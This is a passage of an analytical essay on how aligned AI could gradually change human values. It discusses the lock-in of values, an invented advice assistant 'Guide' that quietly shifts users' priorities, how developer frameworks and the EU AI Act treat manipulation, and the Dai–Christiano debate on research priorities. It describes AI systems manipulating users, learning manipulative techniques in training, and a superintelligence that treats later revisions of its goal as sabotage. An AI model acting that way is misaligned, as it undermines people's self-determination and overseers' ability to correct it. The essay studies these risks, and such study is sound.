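The result depends heavily on the changes being independent, with nothing pulling values back or steadily pushing them in one direction. A steady push can make resemblance fall much faster. Suppose each generation's values are an arrow, and the resemblance score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A score of 0.95 is then a turn of about 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same direction bring the score to about zero.

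If something holds values in place, resemblance stops falling. Suppose half of the score depends on genes that never change, and only the other half, which is cultural, drifts. For neighbouring generations still to score 0.95, the cultural half must score 0.9 from one generation to the next. Resemblance to the first generation is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

| Generations | Everything drifts | Half stays fixed |
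|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column shows why Dearnaley worries so much about genetic engineering. He thinks the genetic part of human values currently pulls people back when culture swings too far. If people can edit that part as well, the middle column describes their situation instead.

A low score measures difference, which may be an improvement, as Dearnaley accepts. He thinks values have moved fairly consistently for several centuries towards more equality and concern for more people, and that this was a useful response to real changes in society. He fears changes that have no such reason. One reader couldn't see what would cause them, and argued that if values changed only when people found inconsistencies in them, change would stop once people had resolved those inconsistencies.

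Dearnaley replied that much cultural change is as arbitrary as changes in skirt length. Such fashions normally pass, but editing people's motives could make them permanent. In his example, a society decides that everyone should love blue cheese, so people have themselves edited to love it and pass the taste on to their children. That change would do little harm, but people might edit loyalty or fidelity in the same way.

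He admits that he doesn't know how such a society would behave over time. Its values might settle down, swing back and forth, or move ever further in one direction as people competed to be holier than one another. His "hunch" is that they would follow a random walk, in which each step has a random direction, through a space of about a billion possible dimensions. Such a walk rarely returns to where it began. But even with that many dimensions, something could still hold values together. People would also choose the steps, and parents who want children they can understand may keep choosing changes that bring their children's values closer to their own.

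These steps also raise a problem for Ammann's criterion of self-determination. The adults who vote for an edit may direct the change as fully as Daniel directed his, but their children inherit the result without having directed anything. Children don't choose their upbringing either, but they can rebel against it, whereas later generations may not be able to undo an edit if they no longer want to.

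### Whether an aligned superintelligence would prevent this

Some readers doubted that a superintelligence could be aligned and still let this happen. One argued that it would understand that people don't fully know what they want, so it would not simply defer to the values they stated at each moment. Another questioned whether a system that clever would foresee a worthless future and do nothing. At the very least, this reader wrote, it could cure many diseases, set up a way to stop people from building another superintelligence, and then turn itself off.

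Dearnaley replied that he imagines the system running a huge research project on what people want, rather than taking them at their word. The project would have to keep up as people change, just as a company doesn't keep making the styles of fifty years ago. He also expects the system to help people decide wisely, since they would want that help. If they still chose to change themselves after reflection, it would respect their choice and align itself with the people they had become.

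This is a good description of a system that serves whoever is alive at the time, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The people alive at the first step would reject the final result, so a system that served them would have a strong reason to tell them where the process might lead. Dearnaley argues that it couldn't predict this, because civilisation is a chaotic system in which small forecasting errors grow, and because the forecast would have to include discoveries that AI systems had not yet made. (He makes the same objection to extrapolating people's wishes far into the future, as CEV may require.) But even without knowing where people's values would end up, the system could warn them that those values were likely to drift.

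The first generation could respond to the warning by telling the system to refuse certain changes, even if their descendants asked for them. Or they could let each generation choose for itself and accept the risk. A superintelligence could explain the choice, but it couldn't satisfy both generations if they wanted incompatible things.

Dearnaley agrees that people could probably solve the problem if they thought about it in advance and built in some protection. He allows that the superintelligence might point out their mistake and show them how to fix it. But he worries that the usual approach to alignment will produce a system that agrees to each decision in turn. He also worries that hardly anyone is discussing the alternative, and his 2023 post on the subject had received no comments.

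In that post, he imagines the AI systems telling their builders that the goal they were given seems under-specified, because their own actions will affect human values, and asking whether this was intentional. Under the correct-objective test, the builders' answer determines whether this is a case of misspecification. If they meant the systems to serve each generation by its own values, the objective is correct, but the outcome is still harmful by the first generation's values. If they meant to protect a future they would recognise as human, they have misspecified the objective. They would then need to write a better one before building the systems, which would require knowing which parts of human nature to protect.

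### Fixing terminal values at once

The reader who suggested that the system could turn itself off also proposed a more direct remedy, which was that people should lock in their terminal values (their ultimate ends) as soon as an aligned superintelligence exists and let only their instrumental values keep changing. The reader expected the superintelligence to reach the same conclusion without being told.

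In the reader's example, a man wants all humans to flourish but believes that people of a certain race are subhuman. He meets some of them, realises he was wrong, and begins to care about them. His terminal value was already sound, but his mistaken belief kept him from applying it to them. Facts can correct such a belief, but the reader held that facts alone can't show a terminal value to be wrong, because no statement about how things are implies how they ought to be. On this view, a change in terminal values is almost always a loss.

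The example works because the man already cared about all humans. If his deepest loyalty had been to his own race, the lock-in would have made that loyalty permanent, and meeting other people wouldn't have given him a reason to revise it.

One of Ammann's readers also distinguished terminal from instrumental values, and the distinction is just as hard to apply here. The reader in this discussion proposed repeatedly asking why you want something. If you reach a goal that you "just want", it is terminal. Dearnaley replied that evolution has blurred the line by making people pursue many useful things as if they were ends.

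He also argued that people sometimes try to change goals that their bodies treat as ends, as when they pay hundreds of dollars a month for semaglutide to weaken their hunger. The reader saw this as an ordinary calculation of giving up some pleasure now for a greater benefit later. The reader seems right about this example, because a woman who takes the drug for her health has weakened an appetite to serve something she values more.

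Dearnaley's religious example is stronger. Many Christians want to become better Christians, and not only to avoid hell, so changing what they want is one of their terminal goals. A superintelligence that locked in all their present ends would defeat that goal. The reader made an exception for people who value the process of change itself, but thought that most people who say they do are confusing instrumental and terminal value. A superintelligence that accepted this view would have to overrule many believers about their own faith.

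### The danger of lock-in

Even if everyone agreed to lock in human values, they would have to choose whose. Dearnaley points out that the values of the late 2020s still include a good deal of racism and sexism. Using the average values of everyone who has ever lived, which might seem less self-centred, would give much more weight to views from before modern science, because only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now. If Mill was right, our values probably contain other errors that we can't yet see, and lock-in would preserve those too.

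Lock-in works because it is permanent, which also makes it dangerous. If the fixed values are part of a superintelligence's terminal goal, it will treat any later attempt to revise them as sabotage. It would stop our descendants even if they had good reasons and near-unanimous support. Dearnaley calls this a "posthumous veto".

Drift can also end in lock-in. Values might drift until some generation edits its children to revere whatever customs it happens to have, after which nobody wants to change them. Letting every generation choose freely therefore doesn't guarantee that later ones will be free. In a comment on *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, Dearnaley adds that "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement", so people may not agree on which changes to prevent.

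He would prefer something that pulls values back without holding them completely fixed. He tentatively proposes evolved-values learning, in which the AI system follows people's values at the time and settles open questions by the instincts that evolution gave them. A genetic change to values would count only if the changed people could survive and compete in some natural habitat with Stone Age technology. Changes made by brain implants would not count.

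Dearnaley's example of a population without psychopaths would fail under this rule, because psychopaths could exploit everyone else if they reappeared, so natural selection would bring them back. The AI system would therefore have to keep giving weight to the views of psychopaths even after there were none. His other example, the edit against dehumanising enemies, could pass if people kept the ability to dehumanise enemies but used it only against groups that had done it first. Such people could still defend themselves, so Dearnaley thinks they could outcompete those with the original tendency.

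The rule ties human nature to a fixed standard and would allow some changes that lock-in would forbid. But it is hard to see why success in the Stone Age should decide which values matter. A gene that made people kinder to strangers might fail the test because strangers were dangerous, and one that made them better at raiding their neighbours might pass. Dearnaley argues that evolved values deserve weight because they roughly track what a species needs to survive and reproduce, whereas an engineer could have given a cyborg any values. That explains where human values came from, but people often have good reasons to resist what evolution gave them, including the readiness to dehumanise enemies, which he would like to edit.

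Some of this conflict would disappear if humanity spread to other stars and its branches changed in different directions. Dearnaley says he would worry less then, as long as each thing he would miss survived among at least some descendants. He expects people to learn to alter themselves long before they could spread that far, so he thinks they need an answer while they still share one planet. If the first superintelligence resists later changes to its goal, they would need the answer before they build it, and he thinks they could build it within five to ten years.

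## How AI developers and EU law treat manipulation

The builders of Dearnaley's superintelligence would have to decide in advance which changes it is allowed to cause in people. Developers and lawmakers already make such decisions about current AI systems, though their rules mostly concern manipulation and rarely mention values.

An invented case can show how far the rules reach. Two million people use an assistant called Guide for advice about work, money and family. Guide tells the truth, and its developers have never told it to persuade anyone. But it tends to dwell on what the user stands to gain, and this nudges people towards personal goals, as the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment briefly did. Suppose the effect builds up with daily use, and after a year users care measurably more about their own success and less about what they owe other people. They like Guide, and neither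 they nor its developers have noticed the change.

### Limits on what a model is able to do

Large AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. This must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google gives no figures for "substantially" or "severe", and it calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage.

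Google runs its own tests, designed to show how close a model is to the level. If a model reaches it, Google prepares a safety case, an argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body has to agree before the public release. Google involves outside experts when it thinks this is appropriate.

Guide would probably pass Google's framework, which classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses a model to cause harm. Nobody is misusing Guide. For the framework to apply, questions about moving house or visiting one's parents would also have to count as high-stakes contexts, and the framework doesn't list which contexts do. Google has added a lower level, for significant but not severe harm, to its coverage of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and of misalignment, but so far not to its coverage of manipulation.

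Google also argues that very costly security for these models isn't justified, because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That is sensible for a propaganda campaign, which people can recognise and answer, but less reassuring for Guide, whose users don't know there is anything to defend themselves against.

When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help with fewer safeguards, another model adds little danger. But if every company's assistant nudges people in the same direction, each company could say that its own assistant has little additional effect, even though together the assistants influence everybody.

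Google DeepMind's research covers more than its threshold does. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that measures how well a model manipulates people (efficacy) and how readily it does so (propensity). The researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to explicit steering by an AI system, non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. A propensity test might detect a habit like Guide's, but the published outline includes no measure of general values and no follow-up weeks later.

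OpenAI used to have a comparable category. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical. It rated persuasion as critical if a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

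OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track persuasion. OpenAI thinks that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", according to passages the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. I-Com's *OpenAI* reports that the company instead handles persuasion through terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and looks for violations after release.

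Zvi finds this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he objects that OpenAI's concerns about persuasion are "mundane and reversible" and that the threat may not stay that way. The evidence so far partly supports OpenAI, since the shift that inspired Guide faded within minutes. OpenAI's point about society also fits Anna's town, where no single system was at fault. But a company that stops measuring an effect won't find out if the effect becomes harder to reverse.

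Tracking a category can also force a developer to make a decision. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. But Guide could change its users' values a great deal without crossing any threshold in the same framework.

### Rules for how an assistant should behave

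Companies also write down how they want their assistants to treat people, and these documents come closer to Guide's case. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts selective emphasis as steering, along with psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts.

Guide emphasises some things selectively, but it is unclear whether it has an agenda. The habit may come from its training text, or from people talking mostly about themselves when they ask for advice. If OpenAI found the habit, it could still treat it as a fault and correct it, as it did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

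In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences or where people could exploit the lack of a rule. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

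By this standard, Guide has failed to give balanced help, and the worry about numbers applies directly to it. The constitution's practical check for manipulation is whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. That check wouldn't catch Guide's habit, because Guide is unaware of it.

If Guide's developers had adopted Anthropic's constitution, their intended objective would have included users' independence. Guide might then have learned the wrong objective in training, or it might be trying to protect that independence and failing because it has too little information about how advice affects people. Christiano allows that an aligned system can make this kind of psychological error. The two faults would need different remedies, and the developers couldn't tell from the constitution alone which one Guide had.

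Anthropic checks its own compliance. In the constitution's introduction, it promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour differs from its intentions, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models (reproduced in Currier, 2026, *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026*). According to hugobowne's notes in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic has an evaluation for this that treats non-manipulation as part of honesty. A test designed mainly to find dishonesty could easily miss Guide, because everything Guide tells people is true.

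Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's constitutional language may obscure who holds power over Claude and who is accountable for it. A citizen can ask a court to enforce a state's constitution, but Claude's constitution gives a user no comparable remedy.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone affected may complain to them. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

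The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The Commission approved the draft in February, and the final version dates from 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

A company can break the ban without meaning to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings from people during training. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned such techniques in this way with simulated users. The ban therefore covers some results of misspecified objectives. But the Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken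 suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm.

To apply the ban to Guide, an authority would have to identify a forbidden technique. Guide deceives nobody, but the Commission's account of subliminal techniques includes influence on a person's "value- and opinion-formation" that the person remains unaware of. One example is misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A lawyer could argue that Guide does this when it dwells on a salary and passes quickly over a sick relative. However, most of the other examples are images or sounds that people can't consciously perceive, whereas Guide's users can read every word. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are high.

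The authority would then have to show that Guide appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The Commission's view helps the authority here, because it is that people must know how an AI system may affect their behaviour to make an informed decision, and Guide's users don't know this. But a minor influence isn't enough, and the authority would normally consider Guide's effect on an average member of the group.

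Harm would be the hardest part to prove. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which broader harm to society may make worse. The list doesn't include a change in values, and many of Guide's users may earn more than before and feel well.

Harm to other people also counts. Suppose Marek, who uses Guide, takes a job abroad and stops looking after his disabled brother, who then becomes seriously ill. The illness is a significant harm, but the authority would have to connect it to Guide and would consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen it. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows for harms that build up over time. This would help the case if Marek's brother had become ill slowly, but it doesn't make a gradual change in Marek's values a harm in itself.

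Guide would therefore probably fall outside the ban. The ban could apply if Guide's developers had discovered that self-centred users spend more, and had trained it to exploit people's insecurities, leading some of them to run up ruinous debts.

In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to steer its users away from smoking, since this isn't likely to cause them significant harm. By Ammann's criterion, the chatbot would be suspect unless the users had agreed to it, because they couldn't direct a process they didn't notice. EU law tolerates some loss of self-determination here because the result is good for people's health. The Commission also permits subliminal techniques in a language course whose users give free and informed consent, which Ammann could more easily accept.

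The Commission does mention values in its guidelines on a neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), which covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. It warns that services designed to keep children dependent could help shape their values and beliefs. Even there, the significant harm it identifies is physical and psychological.

| Rules | Threshold | Who checks | Kind of change covered | Result for Guide |
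|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Ability to cause substantial change and severe harm | Google | Beliefs and behaviour | Not caught, since nobody is misusing it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None for persuasion since April 2025 | OpenAI, for other risks | None of these | Not caught |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda | OpenAI | Mainly beliefs and decisions | Arguable, because of selective emphasis |
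| Anthropic's constitution | No numerical threshold | Anthropic | Beliefs, actions and independence of thought | Caught in principle, if someone detects it |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Forbidden technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm | National authorities | Behaviour, including through beliefs and values | Probably not caught |

### What researchers would have to measure

An authority investigating Guide would need to know what people would have decided without it. Suppose that 50 of every 100 users with a job offer abroad would accept it without Guide, that 52 accept after talking to Guide, and that Guide never talks anyone out of going. Then only 2 of those 52 went because of Guide, so the chance that Marek is one of them is about 4 per cent, and his brother would have a weak case. Yet among 100,000 users with such offers, 2,000 would have gone abroad because of Guide.

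The Commission doesn't require the effects to have fully materialised, so an authority could rely on evidence about groups of users. The authority would still have to decide whether a change of 2 percentage points is "appreciable". Consumer law, which the Commission recommends as a guide, doesn't set a numerical threshold either, because its average consumer test isn't statistical.

Researchers could at least test whether the decisions were informed. They could tell a random half of new users that Guide tends to stress personal gain, and show them what its advice has left out. If those users decided differently from the rest, that would suggest the others lacked information that mattered to them. If both halves decided alike, the researchers would need a comparison group without Guide, since people may have read the warning and still come to care more about themselves.

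To apply Google's threshold, evaluators would need a way to add up small effects. An assistant that ruins ten people does a very different kind of damage from one that makes a million people slightly more selfish, and "severe scale" gives evaluators no way to compare the two. Testing how much a model can manipulate people when instructed to may also reveal little about what it does in ordinary use. To assess Guide, evaluators would have to observe ordinary conversations over several months and measure users' values as well as their attitudes to particular questions.

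OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable. This is reasonable, because a company can't enforce a threshold it can't measure. But the condition can become circular, since a company has less reason to develop a measurement for a risk it doesn't track. Outside researchers could solve this problem by developing a reliable test of lasting changes in values. The test would also produce evidence on whether the changes are hard to reverse, which is another of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk.

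Anthropic's standard still lacks a measurement of balance. Researchers could give an assistant a thousand dilemmas and count how often it raises the user's own goals and obligations to other people. This would be cheap and need no human participants, but the researchers would have to decide what a balanced answer looks like. Advisers from different religious and political traditions would give different proportions, so an average of their advice wouldn't be neutral. Anthropic could publish the proportions it considers acceptable, either as exact figures or as a range, and let outsiders check Claude against them.

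Outsiders could carry out such an audit with an ordinary account, but it would show what an assistant emphasises, not how this affects its users. To find out whether users change over a year, outsiders would need the company's help, which none of these rules requires, or would have to recruit and follow thousands of people themselves.

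## The dispute between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano over how to divide research

A year-long study of thousands of users would occupy researchers who could otherwise work on misspecified objectives. In late 2018, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano discussed how to divide researchers between that problem and harmful value change, in the comments on Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. Both thought harmful value change was a real problem, but they disagreed about how much harm it could do, how far research could reduce that harm, and whether the work could wait for AI systems that could help with it.

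### Human judgment in unfamiliar conditions

Dai's argument begins with a known weakness of machine learning. A classifier that learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs may fail on night-time ones because they differ from its training data, a problem called distributional shift. It may also fail on an adversarial example, such as a photograph altered very slightly to fool it. Dai sees no reason to think human value judgments are free of such faults, since people also learned to judge from a limited range of situations.

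An AI system could trigger these faults while trying to help. It could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. It could offer them things they can't resist, like games more addictive than today's. While searching for what people like best, it could find an option they like only because of a flaw in their judgment. If they asked for help with a moral question, it could give them a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

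The comparison with machine learning led Dai to suspect that people judge sensibly in a small region of possible situations and badly almost everywhere outside it. That would make these flaws worse than software bugs, which cause trouble only in rare cases. He imagines somebody playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. She has to decide whether she may switch it off, whether saving the game first matters if she never means to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Keeping the game running isn't a safe default, because if the creatures don't matter, she may be wasting resources that could do a lot of good elsewhere.

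An AI system that faced such a question could ask its user, but Dai worries that it might not be able to ask without influencing the answer. Suppose Anna's planning assistant has to find out whether she minds seeing less of her mother. It could ask whether she feels she is neglecting her mother, or whether she is enjoying her free Sundays, and Anna might sincerely answer yes to both. A very cautious assistant would ask nothing and make poor but safe choices, or none, while a less cautious one might change her values even as it tried hard not to. The experiment in which chatbots shifted people's priorities despite instructions not to promote any values gives this worry some support, although the shift soon faded.

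Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who joined several of these discussions, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. This ability has worked well in environments very different from those where humans evolved. Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning, pointing out that if someone's grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, they object out of instinct.

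Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and one can produce so much confidence that it overrides the other. He cites Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders got past both checks, and he expects a powerful AI system to do this more often.

These examples show that human judgment can fail badly, but they don't show how often it would fail with a well-meaning adviser. The analogy with classifiers can't settle that either. Dai has since said he would love to see empirical evidence of how large the problem is.

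He also warned that people could use AI systems to change other people's values. An attacker can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values, so an AI system can learn the task by practice. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to score. Blocking all outside contact would work, but it would also stop the person from learning anything. People who are certain of simple values therefore have an advantage, because they can block every challenge to them, whereas someone who is unsure what matters has to keep listening. Better intent alignment would only make these attacks more reliable, because the attacker's system is already doing what its owner intends.

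### Whether there are true values to get wrong

Christiano preferred to describe the problem by saying that society's values will change over time and that people have preferences about how those values change. Dai objected that this assumes an answer to a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true.

He asked readers to imagine saying the same about mathematicians, that their beliefs will change and that they have preferences about how. Many mathematicians would reject this description because they want true beliefs, and their views about how their beliefs should change are only their best guesses about how to reach the truth. If there are moral truths as well, people may be wrong about their own values and about how those values should develop.

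Dai argued only that nobody can yet be certain that true values don't exist. If they do, an AI system that follows people's preferences about moral change may not be doing enough. It might have to help people discover what is really valuable, which could involve solving very hard problems in philosophy. Dai also thought Christiano's description made failure sound less serious than it could be. If values develop in a way people didn't prefer, the future still serves somebody's values, but if there are true values and the future serves the wrong ones, it could lack nearly everything worth having.

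The second point seems weaker than the first. Someone who doesn't believe in moral truth can still regard a change as a complete disaster by her current values, as Gandhi would regard taking the pill that would make murder acceptable to him. Believing in moral truth might make someone less worried about change, because some of it may lead people closer to the truth.

Dai's main argument doesn't depend on the existence of moral truths either. A reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard. Dai replied that people's value judgments may become close to random outside familiar conditions, and that it seems wrong to treat random answers as somebody's real values.

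Metaethics matters more to the remedy. If there are moral truths, an assistant that gives Anna an argument about family duty should first try to find out whether the argument is sound. If there are none, it could check whether she would have wanted arguments of that kind to change her. Developers would have to build quite different tools for these two jobs, and Dai argues that they shouldn't assume the first kind is unnecessary and build only the second.

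### The two estimates

Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance of AI that is clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective years". The phrase seems to mean years measured by how much thinking and change they contain, so that several could fit into one calendar year if AI sped everything up. He guessed that in those cases, failures of intent alignment would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value. This gives an expected loss of

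1/3 × 20% ≈ 6.7%

or about 0.3 per cent for each of the 20 years. He thought work on how society's values develop might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

Dai thought the risk of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as high as the risk from badly motivated AI, and he put both above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrives within 20 subjective years. His figures are probabilities of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, while Christiano's figure is an average share of value lost. The two measures are close if a catastrophe destroys nearly all value, so the two researchers roughly agreed about badly motivated AI and disagreed mainly about value change. Neither derived his figures from a model or from data.

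Christiano's "ten times" compared what work on the two problems could achieve, but Dai took it to mean that value change would reduce the future's value by only 2 per cent, a tenth of 20 per cent. Christiano's guess doesn't imply that the loss is small, because a danger can be very large even if researchers can do little about it.

### The argument for concern, step by step

Christiano asked what argument could support a risk as high as Dai's. Dai said that he had arguments, but that the two of them had discussed the subject before without getting close to agreement. Christiano had meanwhile written out one version himself:

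1. The values people act on may be very sensitive to changes in their surroundings.
2. They may change so fast that a single generation's change could halve the value of the future.
3. AI may speed up this drift far more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent it. Christiano gave this a probability of perhaps 50 per cent.
4. A good understanding of drift would make a large difference to how well people prevented it.
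5. It therefore matters how much people understand when they develop AI, because several generations' worth of change could pass before later research made that knowledge obsolete.
6. People may understand drift poorly now, and research could improve this a great deal.

The first step requires explaining why AI would be worse than the many things that have changed people's values before. Christiano suggested three possible answers. Past changes may have been bad too, if we care specifically about our own values. Or human values may withstand the kinds of change that occur in nature but not new kinds. Or we may have reason to accept ordinary change because we have benefited from it, but no such reason to accept new kinds.

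Christiano called the argument "conjunctive", meaning that all its steps have to hold. A small calculation shows how much this matters. If each of the six steps has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has a 26 per cent chance. At 60 per cent per step, it has less than 5 per cent. Two people who differ only modestly about each step can therefore end up more than five times apart, which may explain part of the gap between Dai and Christiano. (The percentages are invented.)

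The product isn't an estimate of the total risk, because values could go wrong in other ways. Christiano wanted to explore several arguments of this form. The first three steps concern the danger, and the last three concern whether research now would reduce it. So someone who rejects only the fourth step should think that value change is a serious danger but that studying it is a waste of time.

### Protected reflection and public indifference

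Christiano had two main doubts about this argument. First, he thought that people who care about drift would already know roughly how to avoid it, provided their AI systems were aligned. Values come under pressure when people have to compete, earn a living and keep up with the world. Aligned AI could do the competing for them while they thought things over somewhere quiet. For example, Anna could let AI systems look after her property and defend her interests for fifty years, meet new ideas only when she felt ready, and then take charge again. In Christiano's extreme version, the person lives in a box, reflects and grows at their own pace, and takes control of their resources only once they have matured.

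Dai had objected to such schemes before, and Christiano thought the problems too improbable to change his calculation. But in December 2018, Dai proposed something similar himself. He imagined exact computer copies of human brains living in a safe and familiar virtual environment, with company. An AI system's ultimate goal would be to serve whatever values these copies reached after reflection. Running the copies would take too much computing power at first, so the system would begin by learning from ordinary people. If ordinary people's values later became corrupted, the system might by then be powerful enough to work out the copies' conclusions and follow those instead.

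Judging by the proposal, Dai accepts the principle of protected reflection but doubts that it is completely safe. The protected people could still reason badly. They might conclude that they were living in a simulation and act differently because of it, or favour themselves over the people outside.

Shah also pointed out that sheltered people may misjudge experiences they haven't had. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he tried it. Christiano and Dai replied that protected people could choose to have such experiences when they were ready. That seems right, and it is an advantage over ordinary life, where hard experiences come whether or not people are ready. But people who never choose to have these experiences may go on misjudging them.

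Christiano also thought that most people don't care about preventing value drift and don't think much about how their preferences change. A better understanding of drift won't help people who don't want to use it. Researchers could try to make people care, but Christiano called this "a huge morass" in which they would compete with many other forces.

Dai asked how Christiano could believe this and still expect to lose only 2 per cent of the future's value. If most people are indifferent, the loss ought to be large. Dai suggested that Christiano might think the loss was much larger but that nobody could prevent most of it, or that no loss occurs when the values of people who don't care about drift change. Christiano's reply discussed terminology and didn't choose between these explanations. The first fits better with his emphasis on what work can achieve.

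Research might also change public indifference. Anna's neighbours have never seen a measurement of how their values are changing, so it isn't surprising that they don't worry about it. Dai made a related argument about manipulation. Even if the problem turns out to be too hard to solve, he argued, researchers could produce persuasive evidence that it is, and society could then decide to delay or stop developing advanced AI.

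### How many people should work on each problem

Dai believed in 2018 that about 20 researchers were working full time mainly on AI systems' motives and that nobody was working on value corruption. He argued that one more person might therefore achieve more on value corruption, even if it was a tenth as large a risk. A simple formula expresses the idea:

score = risk × tractability / number of people already working

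Tractability is how much a given amount of work reduces the risk. The formula doesn't work with zero people, so the table assumes one person is already working on value change.

| Problem | Risk | Tractability | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Value change, if equally tractable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value change, if ten times less tractable | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

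The next researcher should work on value change if the two problems are equally tractable, but on intent alignment if value change is ten times harder to reduce. The choice depends mainly on the relative tractability of the two problems, which is the number people know least about.

The comparison also depends on how fast returns diminish. When we divide by the number of people, we assume that progress grows with the logarithm of that number, so that going from 1 researcher to 2 achieves as much as going from 20 to 40. If progress grew with the square root instead, we would divide by the square root of the number of people. Intent alignment would then score higher, at about 2.2 compared with 1 for an equally tractable problem of value change. A new subject may also need several people before it makes any progress, in which case the first one or two would achieve less than the formula suggests.

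Under the logarithmic assumption, the best way to divide researchers is in proportion to risk times tractability. If tractability is equal, this matches Dai's rule of thumb that a risk ten times as large should have about ten times as many people. Dai concluded that at least two people should study value corruption. Christiano thought this was roughly right, although he would put 2 to 10 times more resources per unit of risk into more tractable problems. He said he would be happy with about ten people on motivation for each person on value drift. He also offered to fund work on drift, and said it was a leading candidate for what he would work on himself if alignment ever seemed unappealing.

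There is a risk of counting tractability twice here. When Christiano said that work on value drift might be ten times less cost-effective, he had presumably already allowed for how hard it is. If so, his view matches the second row of the table, not the third. If he meant that one extra researcher would achieve ten times less, he had also allowed for the number of people already working on each problem, and no further division is needed. But he accepted a ten-to-one staffing ratio, which suggests that he had not allowed for the number of people.

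The field is now much larger. In 2025, the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical safety and another 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to an estimate based on a count of AI safety organisations. With 600 people and a risk of 10, intent alignment scores about 0.017. The count has no category for value change. Its closest entries are an organisation working on value learning, with 3 people, and one studying the risk of lock-in, with 2. Because the number of people working on value change is unknown, the next table shows results for several possible numbers.

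| People already working on value change | Score if equally tractable | Score if ten times less tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.002 |

If value change and intent alignment are equally tractable, the next researcher should work on value change until about 60 people do. Christiano's ratio of ten to one also gives 60. If value change is ten times less tractable, the threshold falls to about 6, so value change is still narrowly the better choice if only 5 people work on it.

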